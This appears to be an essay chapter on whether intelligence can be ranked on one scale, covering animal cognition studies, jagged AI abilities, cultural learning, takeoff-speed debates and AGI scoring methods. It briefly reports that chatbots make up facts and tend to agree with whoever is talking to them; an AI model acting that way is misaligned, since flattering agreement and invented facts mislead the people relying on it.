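### Animals in their own terms

Many researchers who study animals also reject the human standard, just as physiologists would not use human digestion as the reference point for all animals. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that psychologists overrate humanlike skills and assume that abilities which go together in people will go together in other species. They recommend a "biocentric" approach, which studies each species' abilities as adaptations to its own surroundings and uses tasks that make sense there. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* points out that the choice of tasks can introduce the human standard even when nobody mentions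 people.

Bräuer and colleagues illustrate this with three species. New Caledonian crows make tools from leaves and can use one tool to get another, but ravens and keas (a New Zealand parrot) solve more puzzles that involve pulling up food on a string. The crows can also learn to work together for food, but they don't seem to understand what their partner contributes. Dogs communicate with people better than any other animal does, but they cooperate poorly with each other, and wolves are better at using physical cues to find hidden food.

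Chimpanzees keep track of what others can see, and they seem to build their night nests towards the tree where they will feed the next morning. But they are bad at finding hidden food when a helpful human points to it. Bräuer and colleagues don't find this surprising, because wild chimpanzees compete for food and would rarely tell each other where it is. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, do better than chimpanzees at tasks that require holding back an impulse. A chimpanzee that hesitates may lose its meal to a group mate, so quick reactions might have been more useful than restraint. Yet in one experiment chimpanzees were more willing than human adults to wait for food. Most earlier experiments on human patience had used money, and people are much less patient about food.

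These cases show that a species can be strong in one ability without being strong in others, but they don't show how often this happens, because the species were chosen to make the point. A species can also have one exceptional skill and still fit a rough order on everything else. Cantlon and Piantadosi's ordering of primates by learning and memory could therefore be right even if no single order covers crows' tool use and dogs' sensitivity to people. The magazine The New Atlantis goes further and calls it "not really a meaningful question" whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent. I think the question has an answer once someone names the tasks, and that the answer will often depend on which tasks they name.

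The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, suggest that "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped our ancestors survive. The traits arose at different times. Our ancestors were using sharp stone tools about 3.4 million years ago, while some kind of speech probably appeared between 2 million and 500,000 years ago. Intelligence seems like one thing because modern humans have the whole set, so we get used to inferring one trait from another. Someone who can talk can very likely also plan dinner. But a sea otter that uses tools might not be able to count. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves to disguise their scent, which looks clever, but they also freeze in front of cars.

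### Strange intelligence and jagged profiles

Inferring one ability from another fails even more often with AI models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds "familiar" or "strange" according to how similar their thinking is to ours. A strange mind can be more or less capable than a familiar one. A mind can also be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar, if it behaves as we do but produces that behaviour differently. A chatbot that passes for a person in a typed conversation is outwardly familiar in its speech, whatever is happening inside it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider dogs more familiar than octopuses, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs, and they expect it to be the strangest intelligence we have met.

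Their argument builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches a normal human's. Chatbots don't meet that standard, but Schneider counts them as general intelligences, along with dogs and octopuses, because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Schneider's term for them is "savant systems", meaning that they have some abilities far above ours and some serious deficits. A chatbot can draw on much of the internet to answer a question, while human working memory holds only about three to seven items. But chatbots also make up facts and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the word "savant", which has fed stereotypes about them.)

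Schneider concludes that strict AGI may never arrive. Even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, they would have to make it worse at the things it does best to match a human, and they have no reason to do that. A machine could therefore become superintelligent without having been humanlike, and people waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning might fail to notice.

AI's strangeness doesn't by itself refute the ladder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the ladder with climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarters mark, whichever path they took. A machine could likewise pass through an overall human level with a very unhuman mix of abilities. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark. That claim depends on the argument about weights, not on how strange AI is.

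Such a mix of very strong and very weak abilities is usually called "jagged". It is rare in people and common in AI models. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, whereas a model can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same. In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when word problems contained irrelevant details like this.

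Particular failures often disappear when a new model comes out, as happened with the 269-word text that Gemini couldn't write. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) accepts that its own example, a chess endgame that Anthropic's Claude Code handled badly, might be fixed before publication, but its argument is about the type of failure rather than this one example. A competent adult usually notices a weakness and compensates for it, as a student does by working harder after a D on a midterm. A model that doesn't notice its weaknesses will fail in ways we wouldn't expect from our experience of people.

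Some jaggedness may come from how networks learn the intermediate steps of a task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studied a network on an artificial task in which the correct steps were known. The network saw boards of records and had to predict the next board, which depended partly on a sum over the current board and partly on what had happened earlier. Learning to predict the boards gave the network only a patchy ability to compute the sums, and the gaps explained some but not all of its wrong predictions. It's hard to check whether this happens in a large language model, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps it needs or uses.

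Jaggedness also makes an average score less useful. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that people benefit from AI only if they can tell where it is reliable. Two assistants that each answer 90 per cent of a bookkeeper's questions correctly would get the same score on a single scale. But if all of one assistant's mistakes involve foreign currency, the bookkeeper can check those answers and trust the rest, whereas if the other's mistakes could be anywhere, the bookkeeper has to check everything.

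### What one result can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence is many abilities, testers shouldn't infer from a bizarre mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from an impressive success that it has abilities beyond the task.

Their main example is image recognition. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network confidently misidentify what is in it. Critics took this as proof that the networks had never learned what the objects were. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. They altered photographs so that a network misread them, labelled each one with the network's mistaken answer, and trained a new network on the results. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary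 photographs with correct labels, so it must have learned something real from the invisible changes. Optical illusions fool people too, but we don't treat that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

A rough scale of intelligence can allow for occasional blunders, just as a chess rating does, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they suggest that, if intelligence were one-dimensional, one egregious mistake would put a machine far below us. They are right that a single failure shows little about a system's other abilities, but it can still refute a specific claim. If a model gets the kiwi problem wrong, its good score on the standard version doesn't show that it can reliably solve school word problems.

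An AI's successes also need careful interpretation. Mitchell describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, presumably because it had already seen the older problems or their answers. Another network learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which often appeared in doctors' photographs of malignant lesions. Tests made for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. A good result may be evidence of broad ability, but only after someone has ruled out explanations like these.

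### When one system wins at everything

The main reply is still the practical one, that weights don't matter if one system is better at every task. A machine that scored 95, 100 and 90 on the three invented tasks would beat the chimpanzee under any weighting. But this reply depends on how finely we divide the tasks. If we split planning a route into reading a map and judging which branch will hold, the chimpanzee might still judge branches better.

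Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks, because they expect us to keep some advantages as long as its architecture differs from ours. That difference is a good reason to expect AI's relative strengths to differ from ours, but not to expect it to be worse than us at anything. A decathlete who is best at running could still beat one who is best at throwing in all ten events.

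Evidence about where people still outperform AI goes out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents used 2024 models, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. People still have a large advantage in the physical world, where robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to a 2026 finding cited in the same paper. But I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are too confident that people will keep an advantage in work that can be done entirely at a computer.

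Whether the robots' failures count as failures of intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes physical skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include grasping with five fingers, while DeepMind's description of artificial general intelligence mentions only cognitive tasks. The choice matters even more for chimpanzees, because most of what they do well is physical.

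## The case that culture and tools made the difference

Intelligence tests measure one individual at a time, but the usual examples of the top of the ladder, such as skyscrapers and jumbo jets, are things no individual made alone. People 50,000 years ago had no farms, writing or metal, but their brains were about as large as ours and apparently much the same in other ways. About 2,000 generations separate them from us, compared with roughly 250,000 since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Humans kept evolving over those 2,000 generations (many adults can now digest milk, for instance), but nobody has found a change in the brain that would explain engineering. A child born 50,000 years ago and raised today would probably learn to read and drive like anyone else.

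Human power grew enormously over those years while human brains stayed about the same, so better brains can't explain the growth. The obvious candidate is cumulative culture, from stone tools and crops to number systems and methods of enquiry. Culture also makes individuals more capable. For example, someone can learn written arithmetic without having a better brain, and then do sums that nobody could do in the Stone Age.

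The step from chimpanzee to modern civilisation therefore combines two changes. Our ancestors took millions of years to evolve from ape-like animals into Stone Age people, and their brains roughly tripled in size. Their descendants then went from stone tools to particle accelerators with hardly any biological change. The argument based on people 50,000 years ago covers only the second change. The first could still have been a rise in general intelligence, or something narrower that made culture possible.

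### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations for the difference between human and ape abilities. If larger brains simply gave people better memory, faster learning and the ability to plan further ahead, people should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. Their alternative, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that young children have special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and acquire most other human abilities through those skills. It predicts that at some early age children will be no better than apes at dealing with objects, but already much better at dealing with people.

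They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The 106 chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the 32 orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived at a care centre in Indonesia. None of them had seen the tasks before. Each did all 16 tasks with a single experimenter, over three to five hours spread across several days. In most tasks the subject faced the experimenter through a window or a mesh panel and chose between two or three hiding places.

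| Task | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Physical tasks, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking a reward as it changes location | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 71 | 66 | 64 |
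| Choosing the larger quantity after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding a reward from a change in shape | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
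| Understanding clues such as pointing | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Fitting gestures to the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children got about twice as many right as either ape species. "The human children were not more intelligent but had stronger social cognition," Esther Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times for its article *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

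The averages depend heavily on two very short tasks, so the choice of weights matters here too. Each average counts three groups of tasks equally. Learning from a demonstration is a group by itself, so its three trials make up a third of the social score. Without them, the children's lead on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to 20. The tie on the physical tasks depends on the stick task, which was a single trial. Without it, the children lead by about 73 per cent to 67, which is still a smaller lead than on the social tasks.

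Herrmann and colleagues noticed that children also led on the tasks about noises, shapes and useful tools, where they had to reason about a cause before acting. They suggested that people may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be broader than a social one, but it still wouldn't be general intelligence.

Age is a bigger problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two. A two-year-old who can match a ten-year-old ape at handling objects isn't good evidence that humans lack a general advantage. Herrmann and colleagues think children pull ahead later because of what they learn from their culture. Someone who believes in general intelligence could say it's because children's brains are still growing, and a single test at one age can't tell these explanations apart. Wobber et al. (2014)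 compared how the abilities of children, chimpanzees and bonobos develop, and found larger differences in the social domain than in the physical one. This fits the cultural hypothesis, but it could also be that children's brains mature in a way that favours social skills first.

The same battery may also be too coarse to show differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Perhaps apes' larger brains help little on tasks with objects. But chimpanzees learned the odd-one-out task that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe in far fewer trials than monkeys did, so the battery may have missed a real difference between apes and monkeys. It could also have missed one between apes and children.

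### Copying more than necessary

The largest gap in the table is in learning from a demonstration. In one of these tasks, according to the Los Angeles Times, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The apes tried to bite the tube and break it open, while the toddlers copied the experimenter.

Children often copy even the parts of a demonstration that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, a demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, where it hit a barrier, and then used the stick through an opening in the front to get the reward. When the box was opaque, the barrier was hidden, and both young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children copied the useless first step. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children kept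 doing it.

The chimpanzees' approach was cleverer for getting one reward out of one box, but copying everything is more useful when a learner can't see why a step matters. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. Amazonian cooks make it safe by grating it, washing it and leaving it for days. Poisoning from poorly prepared cassava can take years to show, so a cook who dropped a step that seemed pointless might never find out what had gone wrong.

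Small improvements in copying can make a technique last much longer. If each generation copies it correctly with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, or 10 when p is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), uses a version of this calculation, based on work by Lewis and Laland, to suggest that culture could become much more useful quite suddenly as a species gets better at copying.

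Apes do have cultures. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that wild populations of every great ape species differ in ways that genes and surroundings don't fully explain, though researchers still disagree about what kind of copying is involved. Captive apes can also learn to imitate a trainer on request, and brain scans taken before and after such training showed structural changes that matched their improvement. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, first concluded from several studies that children imitated while chimpanzees "emulated", meaning that they aimed for the same result in their own way. Tomasello (2018) acknowledges that he had to soften this conclusion after later research. Chimpanzees can copy, but they seem to do so less readily and less exactly than children.

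### Apes raised by people

Much of the children's social advantage could come from their upbringing and from who tested them. The primatologist Frans de Waal objected in the Los Angeles Times that the toddlers, unlike the apes, had worked with a member of their own species. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) discussed the comparison in *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, a letter to *Science*, the journal that had published the original study.

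Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed the point about human testers, noting that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the other participant was human or ape. The apes had also approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and boldness was unrelated to social scores. This makes fear of the experimenter an unlikely explanation, but an ape that is not afraid may still not understand what pointing means.

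Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list several other differences between the apes and the children in studies of this kind. The apes sit behind bars or mesh, are usually much older, and have rarely spent their infancy with adults who point at things and hand them over. Leavens and colleagues compare this with early intelligence tests in the United States, on which recent immigrants scored worse than people who had lived there for years. The psychologists who ran those tests attributed the lower scores to ancestry, when they should have considered how well the immigrants knew English and American customs.

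Even a small difference in procedure can affect how apes compare with children. In one study, about half of a group of one-year-olds pointed to a toy from where they were, while all ten apes walked up to some food before gesturing for it. But the children were less than two metres from the toys, while the apes started six metres from the food. When Leavens and others placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, about half of the chimpanzees also gestured without moving closer.

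The effects of upbringing are easier to see in apes that people have raised. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* describes the childhood of the chimpanzee Panpanzee and the bonobo Panbanisha, who grew up together at a research centre in Atlanta. Their carers spoke English to them, gestured, and used a keyboard of symbols that stood for words. They brought a printed version of the keyboard when they went foraging in the forest.

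The Association for Psychological Science's *Study Suggests Environment May Impact Apes’ Ability to Understand Declarative Communication* describes how Heidi Lyn, Jamie Russell and William Hopkins compared apes with this kind of upbringing to chimpanzees whose contact with people was mostly limited to feeding and basic care. The apes from the richer environment were better at using a person's signals to choose the right object. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better than apes on average. But Leavens and colleagues report that two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, a chimpanzee called Erika and an orangutan called Chantek, did about as well as the children.

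Tomasello and Josep Call (2008) use the same kind of evidence to defend the comparisons in a reply to the primatologist Christophe Boesch. They argue that there is no evidence that captive apes are less able than wild ones, and that apes raised by people seem more able. If so, captivity probably didn't make Herrmann's chimpanzees look worse than wild chimpanzees would have. But German toddlers have had a human upbringing, which sanctuary chimpanzees mostly haven't, so it is still hard to attribute the whole gap to evolution.

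Many sanctuary apes are orphans, so losing their mothers might also explain the apes' low scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* found no difference between 14 orphans and 14 mother-reared apes on social tasks. On physical tasks, which 12 apes from each group took, the mother-reared apes did better. The samples are so small that the result could easily change, but it suggests that being orphaned doesn't explain why Herrmann's apes did so badly on the social tasks.

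Some researchers think that a human upbringing gives apes a fundamentally more human mind, a view that *What's Special about Human Imitation?* calls the most extreme version of the "enculturation hypothesis". The achievements of these apes don't support that view. Even the bonobo in the keyboard study that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, who had used symbols since infancy, fell far behind the child. Differences in rearing probably account for a good part of the gap in understanding pointing, but they don't explain why a child in a talkative household learns to talk and an ape in a similar one doesn't.

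### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument from culture to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree with the critics who say that species can't be ranked on one scale, but their main objection is that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained power through knowledge and technology, with little change in their biology. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

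Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think human ability should include the tools people use. A spreadsheet lets an accountant do things that would otherwise be impossible, and AI is one more tool. Narayanan and Kapoor say human intelligence "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum of intelligence" because people can absorb other intelligences into their own. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

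One reply is that the capacity for culture is itself a cognitive difference. A chimpanzee could live in a library for years and learn almost nothing from the books. Something in the human mind lets people learn what others have worked out. Herrmann and colleagues think it is a set of social skills, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think it is greater capacity throughout the mind. Individual brainpower doesn't explain everything since the Stone Age, as the ladder implies it does, but differences between individual minds may still explain why humans got that far and chimpanzees didn't.

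A second reply is that AI may not need people to use tools, since agents already use them on their own. A person working with an AI can always match it by accepting whatever it suggests, so the claim that AI can't outperform people who use AI is nearly true by definition, and would hold even if the person contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

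Narayanan and Kapoor expect chess to be unusual, because few real tasks depend so much on speed. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation isn't strong evidence that someone was persuaded to act against their own interests. But a donation still costs the giver money, and the people AI outperformed were professionals.

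*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a related worry. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to jobs that used their brains, and it isn't clear what they would move to if machines took over brainwork too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program that is very good at planning bank transfers still can't make one without access to an account. Distinguishing intelligence from power is useful here because it draws attention to what people allow an AI to do, but it is less reassuring if people grant that access because the AI is good at the job.

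### What the jump to humans says about AI

People who expect sudden progress in AI often point to human evolution. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) makes a rough comparison between the two timescales. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split are 1.4 per cent of that time. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about a year, which is how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level if it followed the same timetable.

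The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes that this tells us much about AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee has to find food, compete with rivals and raise young, and abilities that would eventually lead to physics may do little to help with any of these. Natural selection also can't plan ahead. An individual who passes on a useful discovery may benefit its group for generations but have few extra surviving children as a result. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years, and progress was quick once selection began to favour such changes.

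AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful all along. If a simple change would make a model much better at science, they have good reason to make it quickly, so large improvements shouldn't pile up unused. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without setting up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had pursued sales from the start would have grown more steadily.

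In a reply that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky thinks the important fact about chimpanzees is that they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant requires chemistry, metallurgy and many other subjects that our ancestors never faced, so evolution couldn't have trained an animal for each one. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to work for all of them. Yudkowsky accepts that people had to add new ways of thinking, but says these didn't require new brains. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain could open up so many fields at once, a small change to an AI might do the same.

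Both views can explain the human case, but *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that the case still slightly favours Yudkowsky's. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it reached human abilities quickly, small changes in design must sometimes produce large changes in ability. A reader replied that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence only recently. Its progress since then could have been steady and look sudden only on a scale of hundreds of millions of years.

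Culture may also have removed an obstacle that AI never faced. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Developers can give an AI much of human knowledge from the start by training it on human writing, so AI doesn't have to repeat the point at which people first began to accumulate knowledge.

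Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. He put the chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture at roughly 50 per cent, and the chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI at roughly 30 per cent. If the argument needs both claims to be true and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of working.

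Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the main one. The first (40 per cent) is that advanced cultural skills are not useful to a species until its other abilities are close to human. The second (45 per cent) is that these skills are useful but evolution does not select for them directly, because language needs a listener as well as a speaker and listeners can be deceived. The third (15 per cent) is that the skills are too complex for other animals to acquire. Only the second clearly supports Christiano's argument. The others suggest that an AI could also improve abruptly once it had the right supporting skills. Ngo had some doubts about the second, because chimpanzees and other animals help each other despite similar problems of trust.

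On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical 1969 book about them. Developers also train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills will carry over, so they may not be selecting for exactly the abilities they want. Christiano's argument can hold despite some such mistakes, because developers who miss an idea are still trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select for scientific ability. But if developers miss a simple and powerful idea for long enough, its discovery could cause a jump. Ngo found the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

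## Measuring generality against a human profile

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human level" is vague. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the vagueness by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and by turning that definition into a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

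Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. In the theory, the g factor sits above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, which sit above dozens of narrow ones, such as recalling the gist of a story. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory, so tests already exist for many of these abilities. The researchers took ten domains from it, made each worth a tenth of the total score, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

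| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
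| Long-term memory storage | Name someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the only domain where both models scored zero, because neither retained what it learned from one session to the next. Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long text to read in each session, and make up for its unreliable recall of facts by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. But people also keep diaries and look things up, and Narayanan and Kapoor would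 count those tools as part of human ability.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates what the psychological theory settles from what it leaves open. The theory supplies a list of domains that AI companies can't rewrite to suit their models. It doesn't specify how to adapt the tests to machines, how much each domain should count, whether a model may use outside memory, or how to combine the scores. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' choices are debatable. Knowledge of history is worth two points, for instance, while planning and working out an unstated rule from feedback are worth one each. GPT-5 therefore lost only one point for failing completely to work out unstated rules.

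A score of 100 requires mastery of everything on the list, so many university graduates would fall short. The score also measures only how much of the human profile a system covers, so a model that discovered new theorems would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5 did.

### Scores since GPT-5

The website that Hendrycks and colleagues made for the definition gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5's results to represent frontier AI. It also reports that GPT-5 scored 97 per cent on knowledge, reading and mathematics as a group, but 66 per cent when the memory domains were included.

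GPT-5's total is out of date as a measure of current AI. On a separate index of AI capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. The two scales use different units, so the rise can't be converted into points on the AGI score.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough. Some of the points models lost on reasoning, for example, may have been due to poor visual perception. On one visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a public model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

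At least one of GPT-5's weaknesses seems to have shrunk since then. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding made-up facts, but a year later Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, wrote that the remaining gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. Mollick calls the model "Jagged AGI", but by a different standard: whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer.

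OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why it can be hard to give a model a single score. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the head of Nvidia said after Astra's release that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same, but neither defined the term. ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9 per cent with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software, though the model still had to solve the puzzles.

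*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework with ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report what percentage of them it beats on each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they would give the human comparison group the same tools. Shane Legg co-wrote the framework, although the definition he wrote with Hutter in 2007 made no reference to people.

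So far they have published only invented profiles, because several of the faculties lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to create the missing tests.

### When one weakness sinks the total

A plain average lets strength in one domain offset failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, and would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total score.

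Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change the total instead. The plain average becomes one member of a family called power means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and p controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 1, 1 and 0 in three domains. With p = 1, the formula gives the plain average, 2/3, or 0.67. With p = 0.5, it gives (2/3)², or 0.44. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, its result approaches the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 0, or 0. A system that scored 0.67 in all three domains would get 0.67 for any value of p.

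Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. The measure heavily penalises a single gap, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score less than 40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent by the plain average.

Fourati mainly argues that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason, for example, and many engineered systems are only as good as their weakest part. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles, and Fourati notes that 24 per cent is closer to these results than the plain average is. This is weak support, because there is no reason for percentages on two such different tests to match.

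People with one severe deficit are a problem for the strict version. Someone born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then absurdly put their general intelligence at zero. Memory is a better case for Fourati. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new lasting memories and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. His amnesia limited what he could do with his other abilities without destroying them, so a sensible total would fall a long way but not to zero.

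The result also depends on technical choices. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the geometric mean from falling to zero, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. With ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. Dividing the domains more finely can also lower the result, because it makes a zero more likely. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for reasoning overall, but only 19 per cent when Fourati combined the separate reasoning skills with a weighted geometric mean, because it failed at working out unstated rules.

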